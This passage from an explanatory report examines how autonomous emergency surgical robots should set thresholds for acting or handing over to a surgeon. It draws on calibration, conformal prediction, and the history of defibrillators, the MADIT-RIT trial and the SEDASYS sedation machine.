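The robot should hand over to the surgeon in the range between the values in the last two columns. That range shrinks as delay removes more of the benefit, and with these numbers it disappears once the loss reaches about 89%.

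The formula assumes that the surgeon's errors are unrelated to the robot's estimate, but both may depend on the same poor scan. A surgeon who is right for 90% of patients overall will probably do worse on the patients the robot hands over, since those are the ones that are difficult for the robot. A developer should therefore measure *s* and *c* on such patients. The delay *t* also has to include the time a surgeon takes to notice the call and interpret the scan.

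### Predictive values depend on the patients

The share of a detector's positive findings that are correct, called its positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is as well as on the detector's sensitivity and specificity. If a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, half of whom are bleeding, it correctly flags 475 of the 500 who are bleeding and wrongly flags 25 of the others, so its positive predictive value is 95%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are bleeding, the same detector correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 45, so its positive predictive value is 68%.

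The negative predictive value falls when bleeding is common. If 900 of 1,000 patients are bleeding, the detector misses 45 of them and correctly clears 95 of the other 100. Nearly a third of its 140 "no bleeding" findings are wrong.

A MASH detector that just meets DARPA's 95% targets on a herd in which half the animals bleed could miss either target in the field, depending on whom the medics scan. If they scan everyone near an explosion, few will be bleeding and false alarms will be common. If they scan only soldiers who are obviously in shock, most will be bleeding, and sending someone back to duty because of a negative finding would be risky.

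The robot's probabilities need correcting for the same reason. Suppose the software was trained on data from a herd in which half the animals bled, and its estimates were accurate for that herd. In a group where only a tenth bleed, the odds of bleeding start out nine times lower. If the patients otherwise resemble the training cases, an estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of 0.50, and a robot that treats at 0.90 would intervene needlessly in half the patients with that estimate.

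At Massachusetts General Hospital, a neuroradiologist set the thresholds by hand for software that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head scans. A scan counted as positive if at least three of its slices had an estimated probability of 0.9 or more, as negative if no more than one slice exceeded 0.6, and otherwise as uncertain. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues found that this rule had a positive predictive value of 92% in one set of scans and 70% in another from the same hospital. They attribute the drop to differences between the two groups of patients, but experts had also checked the diagnoses more carefully in one set than in the other, which may explain part of the drop.

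### Calibration

All the threshold formulas assume that *p* is accurate. A system is well calibrated if about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 0.30 probability of bleeding are in fact bleeding. If only 15 are, the system is overconfident and will treat the wrong patients even with a well-chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.32, a robot that reports 0.40 when the true probability is 0.20 will treat someone it should have passed to the surgeon.

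Software can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it may reliably give bleeding patients higher numbers than others while all its numbers are too high. Developers often report ranking ability because it is convenient for comparing systems, but a threshold depends on the numbers themselves. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) reports on models that use gene activity to predict deaths from sepsis. When the researchers tested the models on groups of patients from other studies, those that ranked patients better often had larger calibration errors.

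Injured anatomy makes this problem worse. A large pool of blood can push organs out of place, and a torn vessel may not resemble any vessel in the training data. A neural network will still produce a probability, and the usual training method does not force it towards 0.5 when the scan is unfamiliar. The developer can check calibration only on injuries with enough confirmed cases, and those are mostly the injuries the software has already learned.

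People are often poorly calibrated as well. Nixon and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 553 medical practitioners, who widely overestimated the probabilities in four clinical scenarios. Handing a case to a surgeon therefore does not guarantee a more accurate probability estimate, although the surgeon may know things about the patient that the robot can't measure.

### Methods that abstain or guarantee an error rate

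Selective prediction lets software decline to answer. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes its aim as limiting errors among the predictions people use, while using as many predictions as possible. For a robot, declining to answer means handing over to a person or taking a temporary measure.

Conformal prediction can attach a guaranteed error rate to almost any model. The developer takes patients with a confirmed diagnosis whose data weren't used in training, scores how badly the model's output fits each true diagnosis, and finds the score that only about 10% of these patients exceed. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score stays within that limit. The list will include the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average. The robot can act if the list contains only "bleeding", and hands over to a human if it contains both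 "bleeding" and "not bleeding".

The guarantee holds however the model works, provided that the new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, which roughly means that they could have come from the same pool in any order. A calibration set of pigs with surgical wounds does not meet this condition for soldiers with blast injuries.

A method's lists can also include the true outcome as often as intended and still not be much use. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports that the lists met their target of including the true outcome about 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes. A robot that produced such lists at the same rate would call the surgeon for nearly three patients in four, and where there was no surgeon, it would usually have no answer.

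Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, identifies two mistakes that medical papers often make about conformal prediction. One is to treat its guarantee, which is an average over many patients, as the probability that the answer is right for one particular patient. The other is to claim that it protects against every change in the patients. Some versions can withstand certain kinds of change, but the developer has to specify those kinds in advance. Hullman also criticises people who dismiss the whole approach because of its simplest version, since newer ones can give separate guarantees for particular groups.

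When the software abstains on the hard cases, the remaining patients no longer resemble the calibration set, so the original 90% may not hold for the patients the robot treats. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method and suggests calibrating only on the accepted cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by setting limits directly on the predictive values of the cases for which their software gives a result. On the head scans, they aimed for a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. The software gave no result for 14% of scans and produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single conventional threshold with the same negative predictive value. This is probably the most useful guarantee for an emergency robot, but it too depends on the calibration data. On a second set of 827 scans, which a senior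 neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care, the negative predictive value fell short of its target. The researchers think the routine labels they used for calibration had missed some abnormalities.

Even a reliable measure of uncertainty may be the wrong basis for a handover. *Selective Prediction Intervals* points out that its software abstains on hard cases, whereas some users care about whether acting is likely to do more harm than good. A robot that estimates a 0.50 probability of bleeding is as unsure as it can be, but it should still treat if nobody is coming and the action threshold is 0.09. A robot that estimates 0.05 is fairly sure that the patient is not bleeding, but under the formula for a fallible surgeon, it should call one if the surgeon can answer quickly. A handover threshold should therefore depend on *B*, *H* and the delay as well as on the software's confidence.

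### A test on gallbladder operations

A recent surgical study shows how an average guarantee can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Before clipping anything in a gallbladder removal, the surgeon should clear enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder, a check called the critical view of safety. Most bile duct injuries happen because the surgeon mistakes one structure for another. The robot SRT-H, which clipped and cut these structures in gallbladders from dead pigs, would need to pass the same check in a patient.

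In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) built software that analyzes video of the last 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip, then either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to look again. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. The researchers set the threshold in the standard way, so that the software would wrongly confirm about 10% of the videos with an insufficient view on average.

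In a test on 300 videos from 18 countries, the software wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient ones (10.5%), almost exactly the intended rate. The errors were more common among videos that had divided the experts. The software wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21%) that one of the three experts had considered sufficient, compared with 17 of the 199 (9%) that no expert had passed. It had learned from experts, so it gave higher scores to videos that some experts would accept. Xiang and colleagues prove, under a simplified model of how experts vote, that more accurate software concentrates its errors further in these disputed videos if the threshold controls only the average error rate. Their comparison of 11 versions of the software suggests the same but is not conclusive.

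The researchers then set a stricter threshold, with separate limits for disputed videos, premature confirmations, and particular countries and equipment makers. With this threshold, the software wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, but it confirmed only 10% of the sufficient views in time, down from 35% with the standard threshold. Because there were so few disputed videos, the true error rate on them under the standard threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 37%. No surgeon used the software during an operation, so the study cannot show whether it would prevent injuries.

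The test also shows that the software's confirmations are less reliable when sufficient views are rarer. In the training videos, 29% of views were sufficient, and 68% of the software's confirmations under the standard threshold were correct. In the test videos, 21% were sufficient and only 54% of confirmations were correct, although the software's error rate on insufficient videos had barely changed. Confirmations under the stricter threshold were no more likely to be correct. A robot that started clipping whenever the software confirmed the view would have acted against the panel's judgment in almost half of those cases.

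Xiang and colleagues also calculated how many cases such guarantees require. To be 90% confident that the error rate in a group is at most 10%, the developer needs at least 22 error-free calibration cases from that group. A 5% limit requires at least 45, and a 1% limit at least 230. Willis lists 21 or more regions of the torso for MASH. Guaranteeing the 10% limit separately for each region would require at least 462 cases, far more than his 100 pig models. The developer could get more cases from simulation, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated patients.

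Surgical robots that take spoken instructions have even smaller calibration sets. The system in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask the surgeon what an instruction means, and its developers calibrated it on 40 instructions. A follow-up, *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), used 120 pairs of instructions and images. Sets this small may be enough for a robot that only asks for clarification, since an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, but not for one that decides whether to open an abdomen.

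### Who sets the value of a needless intervention?

The ratio of *B* to *H* sets how many patients may undergo a needless intervention in order to treat one patient who is bleeding. A ratio of 10 allows up to ten. If half of the bleeding patients would survive without treatment and treatment saves all the others, the same ratio allows up to twenty needless interventions for each life saved.

Choosing the threshold is partly a medical question. Researchers can measure how many patients survive with and without treatment, and how often a needless procedure causes an infection or damages an organ. But no measurement can determine how many damaged organs are as bad as one death. Doctors have made this kind of judgment in stroke care, where clot-dissolving drugs are dangerous for patients with bleeding in the brain. Clinicians interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical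 Imaging* (2021) said they wanted the software used to rule out such bleeding to favour sensitivity, even if that meant lower confidence in its predictions.

Horvitz and Rutledge got their values by asking the decision maker to imagine an instant cure that carries some risk of immediate, painless death. The decision maker states the risk at which the cure would be just as good as ordinary treatment after a given delay. Repeating the question for longer delays shows how much risk of death, in millionths, the person would accept to avoid each extra second of waiting. The method is precise, but its answers depend on who is asked, and for Protos the expert in emergency medicine was Rutledge himself.

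Patients may differ in how seriously they take the harms of treatment, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this to their formula. If a patient considers the harms twice as bad as the developer assumed, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.09 to 0.17. An unconscious patient cannot supply the weight, so the robot has to use a weight chosen by someone else.

*Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) observed that doctors had mainly applied decision analysis to individual choices, whereas many health planning decisions concern groups. An emergency robot's threshold also concerns a group, even though the robot applies it to one person at a time. The group's interests can differ from the patient's. An army short of blood and medics has a reason to count the supplies used in a needless procedure as part of *H*, which would raise the threshold, but the wounded soldier has no such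 reason.

Xiang and colleagues call the permitted error rate "a clinical choice" and consider their own 10% lax for a check before clipping. Leaving the choice to clinicians is reasonable when a surgeon will make the final decision. If the robot acts alone, however, this gives patients no say, and a developer making the choice may worry more about visible injuries from its machine than about deaths it failed to prevent. The developer has to supply the error rates, because nobody else knows the detector as well. But before the robot enters service, clinicians and people who could become patients should agree on how many needless interventions to accept for each bleeding patient treated. The developer should publish that number, since few people could judge a threshold of 0.09 on its own.

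## What happened with devices that already decide alone in emergencies?

Nobody has tested an emergency surgical robot's action threshold on patients, but other devices have been applying thresholds to patients for decades. Automated external defibrillators are kept in airports and offices for anyone whose heart stops pumping. Implantable defibrillators monitor the heart from inside the body and treat it without anyone's approval. SEDASYS, a machine sold briefly in the US in the 2010s, sedated patients for routine examinations. These are not emergencies, but too much of the drug could stop a patient's breathing, so the machine had to react before an emergency developed.

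The three devices also differ in who controls the threshold. The developer fixes it in a public defibrillator, and a physician programs it in an implanted one. In SEDASYS, the developer fixed most of the limits, and the FDA decided who had to be standing by.

### Automated external defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. A shock does not help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it can disturb a heart that is beating normally.

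An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), through the same adhesive pads that deliver the shock. Its software uses that signal to determine whether the patient has a life-threatening rhythm (Philips, 2017). Such software typically measures how fast the signal oscillates, how large its waves are and whether it contains the regular spikes of a coordinated heartbeat. It then selects either shock or no shock.

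There is little time to consult anyone. *LDIAED*, which describes a neural network for these devices, puts survival as high as 90% if the shock comes in the first minute after collapse, about 50% at five minutes and about 30% at seven. These figures are rough, and chest compressions slow the decline, but a cardiologist who needs ten minutes to reach the patient is too late.

Semi-automatic defibrillators analyze the heart rhythm and then tell the user to press a button to deliver the shock. Fully automatic models warn everyone to stand clear and deliver the shock themselves. A bystander using a semi-automatic model can check that nobody is touching the patient, but usually cannot judge whether the rhythm needs a shock, so requiring their approval gives them hardly any control over the diagnosis.

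Neither kind lets a bystander change the shock criterion, but some hospital models let a physician change it. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes fully automatic devices that physicians can program for individual patients, and argues that physicians should decide when and how the device reacts, as they do when prescribing a drug. It cites a European trial of one such device in 117 patients, some on monitoring wards and others undergoing heart rhythm tests. Unlike someone who collapses in a station, these patients had a doctor who knew them before the emergency.

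#### The performance goals

In 1997 an American Heart Association (AHA) task force published performance goals for the rhythm software. They specify how accurate the software should be but not what criterion it should use. A Philips manual lists them alongside the later US standard, known as DF80:

| Rhythm | Goal | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
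| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | Specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole | Specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | Specificity above 95% | 88% |

The last column allows for lucky results in small tests. Philips tested its software on 100 recordings of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's main chambers, and 300 of normal rhythm.

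According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities AEDs*, the AHA left the goals unchanged when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005. The international standard, IEC 60601-2-4, also requires sensitivity above 90%.

They allow ten times as many misses in ventricular fibrillation as false shocks in normal rhythm, although a patient in fibrillation will die without treatment. This can make sense partly because the device can detect a missed rhythm on a later analysis. Rescuers currently stop compressions every two minutes so that the device can analyze the rhythm again, according to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. But if the device misses fibrillation at five minutes and detects it at seven, the patient's chance of survival falls by about 20 percentage points, based on the survival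 figures above.

The developer still has some discretion. *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, from the manual of a Zoll defibrillator, lists an intermediate group between the rhythms that need a shock and those that don't. This group contains fine ventricular fibrillation, where the waves are very small, and slower forms of ventricular tachycardia. It is less clear that a shock helps these patients, and the AHA set no target for them. Two developers can therefore choose different minimum wave sizes for the device to treat and both meet every goal in the table.

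#### Performance in real cardiac arrests

The signal is cleaner in stored test recordings than in a resuscitation, where chest compressions distort it. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports on 285 consecutive patients whose device could analyze the heart rhythm during compressions. Across 3,144 decisions, the device had a sensitivity of 94.9%. Its specificity was 100% for normal rhythm, 99.7% for asystole and 99.3% for other rhythms that need no shock. All four figures exceed the 1997 goals.

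The reported sensitivity may be slightly too high, because every patient in the study had received a shock recommendation at the first analysis. That excludes anyone whose fibrillation the device missed at the start, including patients whose signal was hard to read throughout. Even if the figure is accurate, the device failed to advise a shock in about one in twenty of the analyses that called for one.

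*Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose upper heart chambers were fibrillating while the main chambers beat slowly. The AED at first correctly classified the rhythm as needing no shock. Then the main chambers paused, leaving only the small waves from the upper chambers, and the device gave a shock. It counted waves as small as 0.08 millivolts as possible ventricular fibrillation, a lower threshold than in other AEDs. A higher threshold might have prevented this shock, but would also make the device miss more patients with fine ventricular fibrillation.

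Unusual anatomy can cause the same kind of error. *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) describes a pregnant woman whose organs were arranged in mirror image. From the start of the resuscitation until the fourth shock, her heartbeat produced only small spikes on the ECG. The AED delivered wrongful shocks, probably because it misclassified a fast rhythm as ventricular fibrillation. She died, although the case cannot show that the shocks killed her. Even though an AED reads only a single electrical signal, anatomy outside its usual operating domain may have caused the error.

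#### The bystander's part in the decision

AEDs are reliable partly because of a judgment that people make before the software starts. Bystanders attach the pads to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Suppose a device with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity analyzes 1,000 such people, of whom 250 are in ventricular fibrillation. About 97% of its shock recommendations will be correct. If bystanders attached it to 1,000 people who had merely collapsed, and only 10 of them were in fibrillation, about half its recommendations would be wrong. (The numbers of patients are invented, but the accuracy is close to that of real devices.)

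AEDs are also limited mainly by their dependence on bystanders. According to the American Heart Association's *AED Fact Sheet*, bystanders attach an AED in only 10.2% of cardiac arrests in public places. Raising that share would probably save more people than improving the shock criterion further, since the software already handles most of the rhythms it analyzes.

### Implantable defibrillators

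An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, with a wire leading into the heart. When the heart beats too fast for too long, the device can deliver a short burst of rapid, usually painless electrical pulses (antitachycardia pacing) or a shock. It acts within seconds and without anyone approving the treatment, often while the patient is alone.

The developer supplies default settings and the permitted ranges, and a physician programs the device for the patient. The two most important settings, which together form the action threshold, are the heart rate above which the ICD treats and how long the fast rhythm must last before it does so. In 2004 Morgan, Sterns and colleagues, in *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, counted over 100 settings. Physicians tailored them to individual patients, but nobody had studied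 whether that helped.

An ICD gives inappropriate therapy when it treats a rhythm that is fast but not dangerous, often one that starts in the upper chambers. For years the usual practice was to detect and treat quickly, because a dangerous rhythm can kill within minutes. A trial published in 2012 found that this practice was probably causing deaths.

#### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the same kind of ICD. All of them had a high risk of dangerous heart rhythms but had not yet had one. Moss, Schuger and colleagues reported the results in *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming* (2012), after an average follow-up of 1.4 years:

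| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats per minute | After 2.5 seconds | None | After 60 seconds |
| Treatment at 200–249 | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds |
| Treatment at 250 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 of 514 (6.6%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

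High-rate programming and delayed therapy each cut inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more compared with conventional programming. The risk of death was 55% lower with high-rate programming (95% confidence interval 15% to 76% lower). In the raw figures, that group had one fewer death for every 29 patients. With delayed therapy, the risk of death was 44% lower, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain that difference.

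Patients in the other two groups also received fewer treatments for rhythms that really came from the main chambers. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) concludes that many of the slower rhythms must end by themselves, since patients whose ICDs left these rhythms untreated came to no extra harm. The threshold formula for an emergency robot assumes that treatment helps less the longer the patient waits, but many of these patients lost nothing by waiting, and those who recovered in the meantime avoided the harm of treatment.

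This is the strongest evidence that changing a threshold can change survival, because the groups had the same hardware and differed only in a few programmed numbers. It is not conclusive, because deaths were not the trial's main measure and there were only 71. The trial also did not isolate the effect of a single number, since devices in the high-rate group also waited 1.5 seconds longer before treating heart rates of 200 beats per minute or more. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating".

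It is also unclear why fewer patients died. Moss and colleagues suggested that inappropriate shocks damage the heart muscle. The American College of Cardiology suspected that the pacing bursts might do harm too, and asked whether ICDs should use them routinely. Two years later, Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, wrote that the cause had still not been fully evaluated.

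#### From the trial to routine programming

Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* quotes an editorial in which Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, urged physicians to stop favouring quick detection and wait instead. In 2015 four professional societies published a consensus statement with 32 recommendations on programming and testing ICDs. According to Cardiovascular Business' summary, the device should treat only rhythms of at least 185 beats per minute that have lasted at least 6 seconds.

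That advice was hard to turn into settings because much of the evidence came from one manufacturer's devices, and ICDs from different manufacturers do not offer the same settings. The experts worked out approximate equivalents for each manufacturer. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that nobody had formally tested whether the results applied to other manufacturers' devices, although they considered the data strong and consistent. The recommended settings may differ from a manufacturer's defaults or its own advice.

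Some patients whose ICDs had the recommended settings came to harm, and the experts revised the settings to make this rarer. But they refused to let individual cases outweigh the randomised trials. They pointed out that an ICD records in detail any failure to treat a deadly rhythm, while a patient who avoids unnecessary treatment never knows it. A cardiologist who goes by memorable cases therefore tends to program the device to treat too readily.

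The developer of a surgical robot might be pushed in the opposite direction, toward having it intervene too rarely. If the robot needlessly punctures an organ, it is easy to blame, but if it leaves a patient alone and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of the injury. With both kinds of device, the people who set the threshold learn more about one kind of error than the other. They can correct for this only by counting both kinds of error in comparable groups of patients, as MADIT-RIT did.

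Many clinicians were slow to change the settings. Varma, Jones and colleagues began the study in *How Well Do Results From Randomized Clinical Trials and/or Recommendations* because nobody knew whether the trial and the consensus had influenced practice. In 2022 Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues wrote in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* that adoption in the United States was still inconsistent, particularly for ICDs already implanted, and varied a lot between clinicians. By contrast, Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025) described the recommended programming as widely adopted in Western practice in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*. They doubted that it would suit Asian patients equally well, because more of them receive an ICD after surviving a dangerous rhythm and more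 have heart disease not caused by blocked arteries.

Both descriptions of Western practice could be right if settings changed faster on newly implanted devices than on old ones. One possible reason is that Boston Scientific, which made the ICDs used in MADIT-RIT, changed its default settings in June 2020, nearly eight years after the trial, to make high-rate programming easier to adopt. A new default reaches every patient whose physician leaves the setting alone, so the developer has considerable influence even over a threshold that physicians are free to change.

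### SEDASYS

Propofol is a fast-acting sedative. Slightly too much can make a drowsy patient unconscious and stop their breathing, so its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. SEDASYS, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol without anyone who had that training, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract.

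#### What it did by itself

The clinician chose the dose rate. SEDASYS then calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and continued at the chosen rate. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the system monitored blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. To test responsiveness, it played a message and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply.

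SEDASYS responded to signs of trouble in stages:

- If blood oxygen fell below 96%, it raised the flow of supplementary oxygen to 8 litres a minute, and at 88% or less to 12 litres.
- At a yellow alarm, which for blood oxygen meant 92%, it suspended the propofol. Once the alarm cleared, it resumed at a lower rate.
- At a red alarm for very low oxygen or a pause in breathing, it stopped the propofol, and only the clinician could restart it.

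Other red alarms, such as the one for low blood pressure, did not affect drug delivery. Low blood pressure during a colonoscopy can be a reflex unrelated to the sedative, so cutting the dose may be the wrong response. The developer automated the response only where a signal clearly indicated too much propofol, and left ambiguous signals to the physician. In effect, the threshold for handing over to the physician depended on which signal was abnormal and used no estimate of uncertainty.

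The machine could reduce or stop the drug without permission, but a person had to request any increase above the chosen rate. The starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases.

However, the automatic stop limited the machine much more than it limited the clinician, who could also press a button for an extra dose. The button was blocked only for the first 90 seconds after the previous extra dose. During a red alarm for breathing, SEDASYS warned the clinician but still gave the extra dose on request. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of procedures, and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol given.

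#### The trial and the FDA's conditions

The main trial took place in 2007 and randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites. Half received propofol from SEDASYS, and the other half received the usual sedatives, midazolam with an opioid, which a nurse gave by hand.

During colonoscopies, blood oxygen dropped below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of SEDASYS patients and 15% of the others. The trial's main measure, which combines how far and how long oxygen fell, was also better with SEDASYS. In examinations of the upper digestive tract, the difference on that measure could have been due to chance. SEDASYS patients also woke up faster, taking 2.7 minutes on average after a colonoscopy, compared with 6.3 for the others.

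The two groups received different drugs as well as different methods of control. Propofol wears off quickly whether a machine or a person gives it, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the automatic thresholds. A comparison with propofol given by an anaesthetist would have isolated their effect.

The FDA worried most about patients becoming more deeply sedated than intended. This happened to 12 of 496 SEDASYS patients (2.4%) and 5 of 504 patients sedated without it (1.0%). The difference could be due to chance, but some of the SEDASYS patients did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. None of them died or needed hospital care. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) announced that the machine reduced the risks of oversedation, on the same day that the FDA listed deeper-than-intended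 sedation as the machine's main risk.

SEDASYS took five years to gain approval. An advisory panel backed it by 8 votes to 2 in 2009, but AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA turned it down. When the FDA approved it in May 2013, it limited use to adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. It also required one trained team member to manage the sedation and do nothing else, and a professional trained in general anaesthesia to be on site and immediately available.

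The FDA was willing to drop that last requirement if Ethicon could show it was unnecessary. In one study of 866 patients, the requirement would have stayed if the team had a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm. In another, of 7,430 patients, it would have stayed if an anaesthesia professional had to rescue two patients, or one if poor training was the cause. These demanding tests examined the staff at least as much as the machine. The FDA now lists both studies as terminated, so nobody knows whether SEDASYS would have passed.

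#### Why it disappeared

Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016, after a limited launch at four hospitals, and denied that safety was a reason. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributes the withdrawal to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. Ethicon had recalled the machine in 2015 because disinfectants had degraded its plastic, a problem unrelated to its thresholds.

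Gapinski (2016) found that the economics of SEDASYS were worse than they first appeared. Sedation with the machine cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with at least $600 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional could bill separately, while the cost of SEDASYS came out of the facility's fixed payment for the procedure. A clinic that switched to the machine could therefore end up with higher costs and no extra income. The machine was also restricted to healthier patients, which shrank the market further, and one hospital found that setting it up took longer.

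Clinical experience with SEDASYS seems to have been fairly good. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and more satisfied patients. This is the hospital's own account, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Ethicon's claim that the decision was commercial.

Even so, the FDA's conditions probably contributed to the failure. The main attraction of SEDASYS was that it could work without an anaesthesia professional, but the FDA required one on site. An emergency robot could face the same problem. If a regulator requires a surgeon nearby until the developer proves that none is needed, the robot cannot start out in the remote places where it would be most useful.

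### What carries over to surgery

DARPA's comparison of its bleeding robot with an automated external defibrillator (AED) fits the medic's role but not the decision the robot has to make. An AED reads one signal and either gives a shock or does not. An ICD reads mainly the heart rate and its duration, and SEDASYS used five measurements and could do little more than reduce a drug's dose or add oxygen. Once a robot decides to treat bleeding, it still has to find the leak in anatomy that the injury has changed, then choose a route, an instrument and the amount of force.

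That first decision does have a close counterpart in MADIT-RIT. For both devices, someone has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be and how long the device should wait before acting. The trial gives reason not to assume that a device should treat early just because the condition is deadly. About half the animals in MASH would survive untreated, so some needless operations could look like successes. A developer would need an untreated or later-treated group to tell whether operating early had helped.

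The developer of an AED can test a new shock criterion on thousands of stored ECGs, because the criterion cannot change what is on the recording. Software that detects bleeding on a surgical robot's scans can be tested the same way. This method doesn't work for the software that controls the robot's movements, because each movement changes the tissue it has to respond to next. If the robot presses on a vessel at a slightly different angle from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

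Mistakes are also easier to recover from with the older devices. If an AED misses fibrillation, it analyzes the rhythm again two minutes later. The delay harms the patient, but the second analysis often comes in time. Propofol wears off within minutes. But if a robot cuts the bile duct by mistake, a surgeon has to reconstruct it. Pressing on a vessel is easier to reverse than cutting, so the robot could do it on weaker evidence, even within the same operation.

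SEDASYS could use a simple stop rule because giving no propofol was nearly always safer than giving too much. The worst likely result of stopping was an uncomfortable patient and an interrupted colonoscopy. But once a surgical robot has opened a vessel or released a clamp, stopping may be as deadly as continuing. Its stop limit therefore needs a second rule for what to hold, close or withdraw, and the right choice changes from one step of the operation to the next.

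Surgeons would also find it harder to collect the evidence. MADIT-RIT could compare thresholds because 1,500 patients had nearly identical devices that recorded every treatment, and even so, its survival result was based on only 71 deaths. Emergency robots will treat fewer patients, with more varied injuries. Several hospitals could pool their cases and randomly assign patients to one of two thresholds that experts consider equally defensible, but they would probably need years to detect a difference in survival as large as the one in MADIT-RIT.

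## Can a supervising surgeon intervene in time?

A surgeon who is already watching can usually step in if an emergency develops over several minutes, but almost certainly can't if it develops over a few seconds. In between, much depends on whether the robot can keep the patient stable while the surgeon works out what is happening. Nobody seems to have published how long surgeons need to take over from an autonomous surgical robot, so any estimate has to combine simulated emergencies on ordinary surgical robots with studies of drivers.

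### From noticing to acting

To intervene, a surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, take the controls and act. *J*, the time a person needs to reach a judgment, covers only understanding and deciding. Suppose the imaginary bedside robot starts to seal the wrong vessel. If the surgeon takes 5 seconds to notice, 30 to understand and decide, 3 to take the controls and 10 to release the vessel, the intervention takes 48 seconds.

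The most useful surgical timings come from *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026), a Dresden study of six teams in 18 simulated cardiac arrests. The teams used two robots that a surgeon controls from a console, the da Vinci Xi and the Hugo RAS. When the monitor showed ventricular fibrillation, they had to undock the robot (detach it completely from the patient) and start chest compressions.

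| Interval | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the arrest to start of undocking | 13 seconds | 1–41 |
| Undocking the da Vinci | 21 seconds | 18–26 |
| Undocking the Hugo | 41 seconds | 30–51 |
| Start of the arrest to chest compressions | 46 seconds | 20–106 |
| Start of the arrest to the first shock | 89 seconds | 41–186 |

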